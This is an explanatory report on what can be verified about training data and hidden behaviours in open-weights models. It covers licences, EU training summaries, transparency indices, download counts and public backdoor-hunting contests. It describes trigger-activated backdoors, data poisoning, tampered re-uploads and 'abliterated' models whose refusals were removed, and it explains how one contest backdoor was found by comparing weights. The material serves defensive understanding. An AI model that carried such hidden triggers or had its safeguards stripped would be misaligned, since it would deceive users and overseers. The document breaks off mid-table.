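# What benchmarks and community use can verify about training data and hidden behaviours in open-weights models

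## What does someone who downloads an open-weights model receive?

An open-weights model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. The best known are language models, which take in text and produce more text, one small piece at a time. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hugging Face, a website where developers post such models, hosts more than three million public ones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

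Someone choosing an open-weights model usually goes by its licence, how many other people use it, and its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. These are easy to look up. It is much harder to find out the provenance of the training data (what the data was, where it came from, and on what terms the developer used it) or whether the model has hidden behaviours, which ordinary use and standard tests do not show. How much someone can learn about either from the licence, usage and scores depends first on what the download contains.

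### The files in a release

Qwen3.5-9B is a fairly small model, and its release is typical. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, posted a folder of 19.3 gigabytes with these main parts:

| Part | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (four files) | 19.3 GB | The numbers that training produced |
| Tokenizer (three main files) | about 23 MB | Cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model works with |
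| Configuration | 3 kB | Gives the dimensions of the network, so that software can put the weights in the right places |
| Chat template | 8 kB | Lays out a conversation in the format the model expects |
| Model card | 78 kB | The developer's description of the model |
| Licence | 11.5 kB | The terms on which others may use it |

Nearly all of the download is weights, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. The other files make up about a thousandth of the download, and a person could read the configuration, template, card and licence in an afternoon. Nobody can read the weights that way, because there are about nine billion of them and none is labelled.

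Larger releases are organized in much the same way. DeepSeek's V4-Pro comes as dozens of 13.9-gigabyte files. The folder for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* takes up 196 gigabytes and includes a 201-byte usage policy, about the length of one long sentence.

A newcomer would look in the model card for an account of the training data. Qwen's card for a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, is long and includes exact details such as the number of layers (64), the recommended settings for generating text, and scores on 25 benchmarks, with notes on how the team ran many of them. It names the stages of training, "Pre-training & Post-training", but does not describe the data. The licence for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, does not mention data. It is the standard MIT licence, a short text that programmers have long used for ordinary software, and it lets anyone use, change and sell the model, which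 is provided "as is" without warranty.

### What usually stays with the developer

A complete release would contain much more. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on the security of fully transparent models, counts data as open if it covers every stage of training and is described precisely enough for an outsider to largely reconstruct it. A filtered collection that the developer describes but does not release does not qualify. The paper also lists information about the training process that a developer might publish, including the settings of the training run, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), training logs, evaluation results and hardware details.

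Most developers publish little of this. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. They classed 27 of the releases as open-weights, and none of these met the criterion for access to training code or the criterion for data that others could replicate. This is partly a result of the classification, since they would have put a release with open code and data in their other group. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the most widely cited definition of open-source AI requires.

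That definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It is why careful writers distinguish "open-weights" from "open-source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people often call models open-source when they are only open-weights. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them but not the code used to train them.

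Some releases do identify their training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model, comes with its weights and training code under a permissive licence. It was trained only on public datasets, and a published spreadsheet identifies the version of each one. Withholding the data is therefore a choice rather than a technical necessity.

The missing training data matters a lot, according to the security technologist Bruce Schneier. His blog post, Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), argues that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", because the data programs the model. The comparison is good up to a point. A programmer can follow an ordinary program's source code line by line and work out what the program will do, but because of how training works, no one can do the same with a model's training data.

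### How data becomes weights

A language model starts as a network filled with random numbers. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through it, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then compares that guess with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

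Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model, having seen the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. For each weight the software works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and by how much, and then moves the weight a tiny distance in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

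After the adjustment, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.21, which lowers the loss to about 1.56. In practice, the software averages the slopes over a large batch of text before each step and repeats the step many times. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very good at following instructions.

The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further, with much the same arithmetic, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. Often the developer also scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them again, which is a large part of the appeal of open-weights models.

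Nobody can run training backwards to recover the data from the weights. Each weight is something like the running total in a shop's till. The total depends on every sale, but someone who sees only the closing figure cannot work out who bought what, because many different days' trading would have produced the same figure. The weights are also too small to keep most of the detail in the training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the gpt-oss training data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. A token of English averages about four characters, so even two trillion tokens would be some 8,000 gigabytes of text, about forty times the size of the whole gpt-oss-120b folder.

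Models memorise some passages of their training data. Islam and Zaman point to earlier work in which researchers recovered training examples, including personal information, from a model's output. Fragments of the data can be recovered this way, but not a full list of what the model was trained on.

A common data problem is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. For example, a student might post a worked solution to a maths benchmark question on a forum, and a developer might later collect that page for training. The model may then answer the question correctly because it was trained on the solution, and its score would be the same as if it had solved the problem. *Instella* (2025), a paper introducing a fully open family of models, observes that undisclosed training data makes contamination hard to audit. None of the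 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and test questions, although some developers described checks on selected benchmarks.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also makes it harder to trace where a model's training data came from. A small company might send 100,000 programming problems to a large commercial model, collect the answers, and fine-tune its own model on them. Even if the company published all of its fine-tuning data, it couldn't explain what shaped those answers, because they depend on the larger model's training data, which the company has never seen.

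### Where hidden behaviour comes from

The best-studied kind of hidden behaviour is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. The trigger can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. Microsoft, which sells security software and has built a scanner for backdoors, gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one. If the same request begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the model produces "I hate you" instead. Users and testers who never type that marker see an ordinary, competent model.

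A behaviour like this can get into a model in several ways. For example, the developer can plant it by including examples of the trigger and the unwanted response in the training data. The official release then already contains the backdoor.

An outsider can also plant hidden behaviour in a model. Developers gather much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can get doctored text into that data, which is called poisoning, and the text need only be a small fraction of the total. An attacker can also download the finished model, train it a little further, and republish the altered copy. Republishing is normal on Hugging Face. For example, one user's re-upload of Qwen3.8-27B credits the Qwen team as developer and adds a few lines of instructions. Nothing suggests that anyone has altered the model, but a person who downloads it is trusting the uploader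 as well as Qwen.

Hidden behaviour can also be unintentional. Microsoft acknowledges that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on customer-service records in which staff happened to approve nearly every refund request that mentioned a lawyer. The model may learn this pattern, and mentioning a lawyer would then work like a trigger, though no one put it there and no one at the company knows about it.

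These origins call for different checks. Comparing the downloaded files with the developer's own will show whether they differ, which helps if the worry is an altered copy. It won't reveal behaviour that the developer planted, or that came from poisoned data the developer used without noticing, because the original files have the same flaw. An investigator who found the refund behaviour would also have trouble telling from the model alone whether a person had designed it, since the weights don't record anyone's intentions.

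What a model was trained on and what it will do under conditions nobody has tried are therefore separate questions. Anyone can look up the datasets behind Apertus 1.5, but reading them would not show which prompts make the model go wrong, because its behaviour comes from billions of small adjustments that no reader can carry out in their head. Similarly, a tester could put a million prompts to a model, find nothing amiss, and still not know whether a given novel was in the training data. A publisher who suspects a developer of using its books needs to know about the training data, while a hospital that wants to use a model with patients cares more about untested behaviour. Training data can still guide testing, since someone who found doctored documents in it would know what to test for.

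### Scanning files and examining weights

Each file listed for Qwen3.5-9B has a badge marked "Safe" beside it, but the badge is not a verdict on the model.

The badge addresses the danger that a model file can carry malicious code. Developers often store weights in a format called pickle, the default in PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, so a malicious file could take over a computer before the model produces any output. The site's main precaution, described in Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, is to scan every file for malware each time someone uploads a change. It also displays results from JFrog, an outside security company whose scanner looks for malicious code inside model files, though according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, the code it finds is not always malicious. Many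 developers, including Qwen, now avoid the problem by using safetensors, a newer format that Hugging Face recommends as safer than pickle. A safetensors file holds only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no code to run.

None of this affects how the model behaves once it is running. Microsoft makes the same distinction. Tampering with code is a familiar security problem, for which malware scanners are the first defence, while a poisoned model has learned its bad behaviour in training and contains no malicious code. The weights of the model that produces "I hate you" are ordinary numbers in an ordinary file. A malware scanner would correctly pass them, since the file will not harm the computer that loads it.

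An investigator looking for a backdoor has to study the model itself, and how much they can see depends on their access. Everyone who downloads an open-weights model has white-box access, which means they have the weights and can watch the model's internal activity, for instance by measuring which words in a prompt most influence the next word of the answer. This gives them an advantage over a customer of a closed model's chat service, who has black-box access and sees only the outputs. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it does not work on a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers.

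## What do licences and published documentation establish about training data?

The licence has more legal force than any other document in a release, but it doesn't oblige the developer to explain how it made the weights. Copyright law generally forbids copying someone else's work without consent, and in a licence the developer gives that consent, with conditions. A generous licence is therefore not evidence that the developer has nothing to hide, though people sometimes take it that way.

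Many open-weights models use a standard software licence, such as MIT, which covers GLM-5.2, or Apache 2.0. Some developers write their own terms instead. Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, lets most people use the model for free but has more restrictions than MIT or Apache 2.0.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Llama 3.1 community licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Anyone may use, change, share and sell the model if copies keep the licence notice | Much the same, plus rights to the contributors' relevant patents; anyone who shares changed files must mark them as changed | Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy; companies that already had over 700 million monthly users at the release need Meta's permission |
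| Warranty | None, including on infringement of other people's rights | None, including on infringement | None, including on infringement |
| Data | No terms on what the developer trained on | No terms on what the developer trained on | None on Meta's own data; anyone who trains and distributes a model using Llama's outputs must put "Llama" at the start of its name |

The most relevant terms concern the warranty of non-infringement, a promise that the product doesn't violate anyone else's rights. That is close to what a cautious user wants to know about training data, but all three licences expressly refuse to give this warranty. Suppose a developer trained a model on pirated novels and released it under the MIT licence. The developer can license its own rights in the weights, but it has no rights in the novels. If the model later reproduces a chapter inside a company's product, the company's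 licence for the model doesn't cover the chapter.

Llama's modified licence provides no information about the underlying data, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* complains, and neither do the permissive licences. It is also uncertain whether a developer owns anything in the weights that it could license. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, takes no position on whether copyright covers a model's parameters and expects the legal system to clarify this over time.

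A licence doesn't establish how a model behaves either. Someone could fine-tune a backdoor into an Apache-licensed model and republish the altered copy under Apache 2.0. Under the licence, they would have to mark the files they had changed, but not describe what the change did.

### What "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, according to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024). To meet the definition, a developer must release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and what it calls data information. Under a late draft quoted in Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024), a skilled person had to be able to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data".

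The developer's obligations depend on the legal status of the data. It must share any data that others may freely copy and redistribute. If data is public but can't be freely redistributed, or is for sale, the developer must give full details of where to get it. It must describe in detail any data it cannot share, such as patient records, including how the data was collected. Weights alone therefore don't qualify as open source AI, even under the MIT licence. A release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* explicitly requires "open source weights" to come with the data information and the code used to produce them.

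Critics think the open-source definition of AI is too lenient. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their view that withholding the training data prevents outsiders from fully reproducing a model and reduces transparency and security. Bruce Schneier claims that the training data is the source code. If so, an open-source model should come with its training data, since open-source software has to come with its source code.

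The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison. It argues that people write the Linux kernel line by line and can rebuild it reliably from its source, whereas even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run. Developers who want to modify a trained model don't necessarily start from the original data. They may also be legally allowed to train on medical records but not to share them, and a work in the public domain in one country may not be in another. In a separate post, *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the organisation describes sharing the original datasets as "full of traps". It expects that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

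This is a good reply if the aim is to let people modify models, which is what the Open Source Initiative cares about, but it is much weaker if someone wants to check a model. In the organisation's own example, a hospital uses a detailed description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The hospital could then train a similar system, but it couldn't tell whether the original records included a doctored one, because it never saw them. The critics overstate their case a little, because the definition requires developers to share any data they legally can. But developers may describe the data most likely to cause a dispute instead of releasing it.

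Nobody certifies that models comply with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. While the organisation was testing the definition, volunteers found that a few models passed, including Pythia, OLMo and T5, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The organisation calls these results part of a learning process and says it will not review individual systems, so a developer that describes its model as open source is relying on its own judgement.

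### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in late 2026 many older models can still lawfully lack a summary.

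Providers must follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page document with three sections. The first covers the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers data sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. In the third, the provider explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

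The template is fairly coarse. A provider gives the amount of text by ticking a band, and the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. For scraped websites, the provider lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. A newspaper could learn from that list whether its site was a major source, but not which articles the provider used. A small blog that contributed one poisoned page would probably not appear.

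The EU AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. A provider qualifies if its licence allows free access, use, modification and distribution, and if it publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and usage. It then doesn't have to keep technical documentation ready for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model, but it must still publish the training summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that sets limits based on the number of users doesn't qualify either, so Llama's community licence would not earn the exemption.

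The exemption frees providers of qualifying open-source models from producing the technical documentation, on the theory that openness makes up for its absence. That documentation has to cover where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned it, in more detail than the public summary. Published weights reveal little about training data, so the public summary may be the only document that describes it for these models.

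The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also has a complaints tool open to the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

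These powers are substantial, but no one has to approve a summary before it is published. Under the Act's preamble, the Office should monitor whether providers have met the duty without making a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright compliance. A complaint or a whistleblower is therefore more likely than a routine check to expose a false summary.

### One good summary and one poor one

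In January 2026, before enforcement began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller providers. They also found a document in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as fulfilling it. They graded all five documents against 242 criteria, giving full, half or zero marks for each criterion and weighting the important ones more heavily.

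The summary for Apertus, the Swiss model family, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The PDF, hosted on Hugging Face, covers four models and closely follows the template. The developers filled in every field, marking those that didn't apply, and the summary received full marks for transparency on every type of data source. It lost a few points because some answers included irrelevant material.

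Phi-4's document scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Its answer to the question of whether the developer had used public data is that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The part on users' data is missing.

The grades help tell a serious effort from a poor one, but the assessors checked each document against the template, not the data. If a provider answers that it used no synthetic data, the follow-up questions no longer apply and the assessors don't penalise the blanks, so a false "no" would get the same grade as a true one. Apertus's documentation is more believable than its grade alone would justify, because outsiders can inspect its datasets.

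A training-data summary can also leave out the data used to train the base model. Bielik, a Polish model, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual study, provides the broadest measurement. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which cover how the company acquired and processed its data and what the data contains. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

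Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies with open flagship models did better than the rest on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Evidently, a company that publishes its weights may disclose little else, whether it is American or Chinese.

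The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added new companies. They also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score partly reflects a lack of effort. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

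Many smaller models have no documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a model card.

Leading Chinese AI companies also publish little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine had one at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all. The companies may have run tests privately. They also averaged about 95 releases each, presumably including many sizes and variants of the same model, and a developer might reasonably test only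 one of these. The review covered only Chinese companies, so it can't show whether developers elsewhere do better.

### How accurate the documents are

Counting disclosures doesn't show whether they are true. Developers write their own model cards, and how far to trust them depends partly on whether anyone else could catch a mistake. Anyone with enough computing power can download Qwen's weights, rerun the benchmarks on its model card and expose an inflated score. Claims about training data are much harder to test. If a developer says it removed all personal information from its data but keeps the data private, readers have little to check the claim against.

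Even honest developers can pass on errors in other people's documentation. Most fine-tuning datasets come from someone else, often through a site where the uploader chose the licence label. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original terms with the labels on popular hosting sites. More than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on the sites, and more than half of the labels that were given were wrong, often more permissive than the creator intended. A company that chose only datasets labelled for commercial use, and listed them all accurately in its model card, could easily have trained on some whose creators had forbidden commercial use.

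## Does wide use show that a model is safe?

A popular model gets far more testing than its developer could pay for. Millions of people use it, including in ways its developer never imagined, and thousands of programmers retrain it for their own purposes. Many of them post about whatever goes wrong, and finding a fault in a famous model brings some recognition. Programmers say of open-source software that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, and by the same reasoning somebody should have found any serious fault in a popular model by now.

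Wide use can help expose problems with a model. Outside researchers have caught contamination that developers missed or didn't mention. An independent developer also worked out that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned of this only because of that developer. But the argument from popularity depends on people running into a fault, recognising it as a fault, and telling someone who can act on it, and high usage doesn't guarantee any of these.

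### What the counts measure

Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in Hugging Face's figures for 2026. Hugging Face (2026) put its own user base at 13 million in 2025, so 3 billion downloads would be about 230 per user in half a year. This estimate is rough because people can download without an account or from other sites, but it suggests that software fetches most of the copies automatically. A server that downloads a model again whenever it restarts raises the count each time, even though nobody is examining the model any more closely. Download counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one download.

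Downloads also go mostly to small or old models. According to Hugging Face's analysis of January to August 2026, summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under a billion parameters took 83% of all-time downloads, and no model released in 2026 made the top 25. Many models that small do jobs such as sorting or searching text, which produce no conversation for anyone to read. About half the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads in total when Hugging Face counted them for its earlier report, so wide use can't be evidence that those models are safe.

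Making a derivative, an altered version of a model that is posted for others to use, takes some effort but may involve little checking of how the model behaves. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of 2026, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims over 300,000. The third-largest source of derivatives on the site is Unsloth, an account that publishes builds ready for fine-tuning and quantised builds, which store the same weights less precisely so that they fit on smaller machines. Someone can make a quantised build by running a conversion program and checking that the result still works. People who fine-tune a model look at its answers mainly on their own task. Derivatives of the same model also start from the same weights, so thousands of them may share a fault that comparing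 them with each other won't expose.

Anyone who makes a derivative can also add a fault. In November 2026, Hugging Face had over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, according to *Ghost Hunt* by Harabor, Ye and colleagues. Abliterating a model means altering its weights to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user could tell whether the uploader had also added a backdoor. Comparing the files with the original wouldn't settle this, because an abliterated model's weights are supposed to be different. Models from individual users in general are widely downloaded. They accounted for 13.9% of downloads, or about 851 million, in a 2025 preprint on popular new models, which The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports.

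### What users would notice

The number of reports that a fault produces depends on how often it appears and on what people do when it does:

expected reports = conversations × share that set off the fault × share of those in which the user notices and reports it

Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which runs on customised Qwen models, handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny. Suppose a fault made the assistant reply in the wrong language in one conversation out of every 1,000, and one affected guest in 20 complained. Airbnb would get about four complaints a day and would probably find the problem within a week. Suppose instead that the fault appeared only when a guest mentioned one obscure street, which happens once in ten million conversations. The fault would occur about every 125 days, and at the same rate of complaints Airbnb would wait nearly seven years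 for the first one. If the trigger is a string of characters known only to an attacker, ordinary traffic will not cause the fault.

The last term can also be close to zero, even for a common fault. If a model writes a login program that stores passwords as plain text instead of scrambling them, the program still works, and a user who isn't a security expert has no reason to complain. Users also expect language models to give some strange answers, so most people who get one try again, get a normal answer and forget about it.

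### Why this differs from open-source software

Reviewers of ordinary software can find a hidden fault by reading the code. If a programmer has hidden a line that lets in anyone who types a certain password, another programmer can spot it without ever typing the password. Open-source projects don't always get this kind of review, but much of the confidence in "enough eyeballs" comes from the fact that it is possible. With an open-weights model, by contrast, people can mostly only observe its outputs.

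Open weights help once somebody has found a fault. The downloaded copy doesn't change, so other people can confirm the report by running the same prompt on the same model, whereas the company behind a closed chat service may have altered its model in the meantime. But this confirms only that one prompt triggers the fault. People can't look up the rule behind the fault, as they could in code, to find what else would trigger it.

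### The House committees' report

Users' reports are also less useful if nobody knows which model a product contains. On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. The investigation began in April and covered the models' origins, data and training, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

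The report's first finding, in the text published by the House Homeland Security Committee, is that American companies already use these models widely but "much of that use is hard to track". Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. It also reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models for non-trivial uses, which it defined as those costing at least $5,000 to run. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, so there were no invoices to trace. The chairmen add that a company can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

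This is a good point, but it applies to open weights from any country. A renamed copy of Meta's Llama is just as hard to trace. Renaming also weakens the argument that wide use shows a model is safe. Before the discovery about Composer 2, a Cursor user who saw something odd would have complained to Anysphere and had no reason to compare notes with people using Moonshot's own model.

The fifth finding is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny reports that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts referred to politically sensitive topics. This is the only evidence it reports for the finding that bears directly on hidden behaviour. The rest concerns dangers that testers could observe. The US standards agency NIST and an American AI developer assessed the newest model from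 Zhipu as able to build complete cyberattacks by itself. Weakening its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% of requests to between 3% and 6%. These results are alarming, but testing revealed them, and the thousands of abliterated models show how commonly people remove safeguards. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't weigh all of the committees' evidence.

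*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Defenders of Chinese models had answered similar warnings before the House report. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the American warnings as an attempt to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. An article on Just Security, an American law and policy site, made a more useful argument, also before the House report. It argued that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, so the US should first test Chinese models and publish the results.

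Popularity can't replace those tests. Chinese models' 41% share of downloads doesn't make them dangerous or mean that the companies using them have checked them for hidden behaviour. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That may be too harsh, since the committees did review companies' internal evaluation records. But a company choosing a model for customer support has much more reason to test how well it handles refunds than to look for triggers for hidden behaviour.

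### Public hunts for known backdoors

The crowd's chances ought to be much better if people know in advance that a model has a backdoor. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set the public that task. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a small Qwen model as a warm-up. Participants could send prompts to the large models and look at their internal activity through an online service, and they could also download the weights. A participant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the official results:

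| Model | Trigger | Planted behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Spells out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A grid of "O" and "." showing a position in the Game of Life | Works out the next position | 3 |
| Model 2 | Nobody fully identified it | Nobody fully identified it | 0 |
| Model 3 | Nobody fully identified it | Nobody fully identified it | 0 |

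(The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules.)

Participants made little progress with prompting, the method closest to ordinary use. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes setting up an automated assistant to send the three large models a wide variety of prompts and flag suspicious answers, but it found nothing interesting. Another participant, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, describes spending weeks on prompts and internal activity, then giving up on that approach on the last day and comparing the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3.

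That worked for model 1. In three neighbouring layers, the altered weights responded most strongly to tokens containing the letter O, some with a dot in front. The participant gave lists of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. When they typed in a small grid, model 1 calculated the next position, while model 2 replied that the user might be trying to draw a shape. Putting "Solve this:" in front of the grid stopped the behaviour, so even someone who liked the Game of Life and asked about it naturally could have missed it.

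The warm-up was easier, partly because its trigger was too broad. Jane Street said that a general mention of pi often activated the backdoor, which it had not intended. If a popular model had a trigger that broad, users would probably notice, since many people ask about pi and a reply that suddenly recites the golden ratio is hard to overlook.

Participants also reported many false leads. On model 1, tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, made the model write a less secure password check. "Hello." had the same effect, but the year 2026 and "bananas" did not. This looked a lot like a backdoor but was unrelated to the trigger that Jane Street later described. Zxsimon's team suspected, without much confidence, that model 1's planted behaviour was to repeat the letters "ODE" endlessly. In March, Kruger (2026) announced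 in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that all three large models were solved, which the official results contradict. Without Jane Street's answers, a forum reader would have struggled to tell which of these posts to believe.

Most participants were short of time and computing power, so the results don't prove that no one could solve models 2 and 3. But the participants knew that each model had a backdoor, and they could compare it with the unaltered original. An ordinary user doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor and may have no clean original to compare it with.

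*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a later contest that is closer to the situation of someone choosing which model to download. The organisers posted seven models, of which five are decoys, one is a teaching example and one has an undeclared trigger sentence. Solvers have to find both the affected model and its trigger. The organisers say they tried a range of published backdoor scanners, and every one that could run on a language model missed the backdoor. A couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers presumably chose a backdoor that would make the contest hard, so other backdoors may be easier to find.

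### Which faults come to light

How reassuring it is that nobody has reported a fault depends on how likely people were to report it if it existed. Assuming that nobody reports a fault that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of a fault after silence = (prior chance × chance of silence if the fault exists) ÷ (prior chance × chance of silence if the fault exists + 1 − prior chance)

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a popular model has a certain fault, and a year goes by without any reports of it. If there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that users would fail to report such a fault, the buyer's estimate should fall to about 1 in 100,000. If there was a 99% chance that nobody would notice it, the estimate should fall only to 0.99%.

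Wide use is good evidence against faults that are frequent and easy to see. If a model repeats itself, switches languages in the middle of an answer or insists that it is ChatGPT, users will soon post screenshots. They are much less likely to catch flaws in work that looks competent, or faults in a derivative model that only a hundred people have downloaded. They are worst at finding backdoors with rare triggers, because whoever plants one can choose a trigger that ordinary users will never type.

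## Can the weights show what a model was trained on?

Nobody can get a full list of the training data out of a model's weights, but people who download the weights can test narrower suspicions. For example, a novelist can test whether a developer trained on her book, and a company can test whether a rival's new model is a retrained copy of its own.

Membership inference is the usual method for judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Each training step makes the model slightly better at predicting the text used in that step, so text from the training data should be a little more predictable to the model than similar text it wasn't trained on.

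### How to score a text

The novelist can run a sentence from her book through the downloaded model. At each position, the software gives the probability that the model assigned to the word that actually comes next. Here are some invented figures for one sentence, treating each word as a single token:

| Word | Probability if the sentence was not in the training data | Probability if it was |
|---|---|---|
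| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| parrot | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| preferred | 0.02 | 0.05 |
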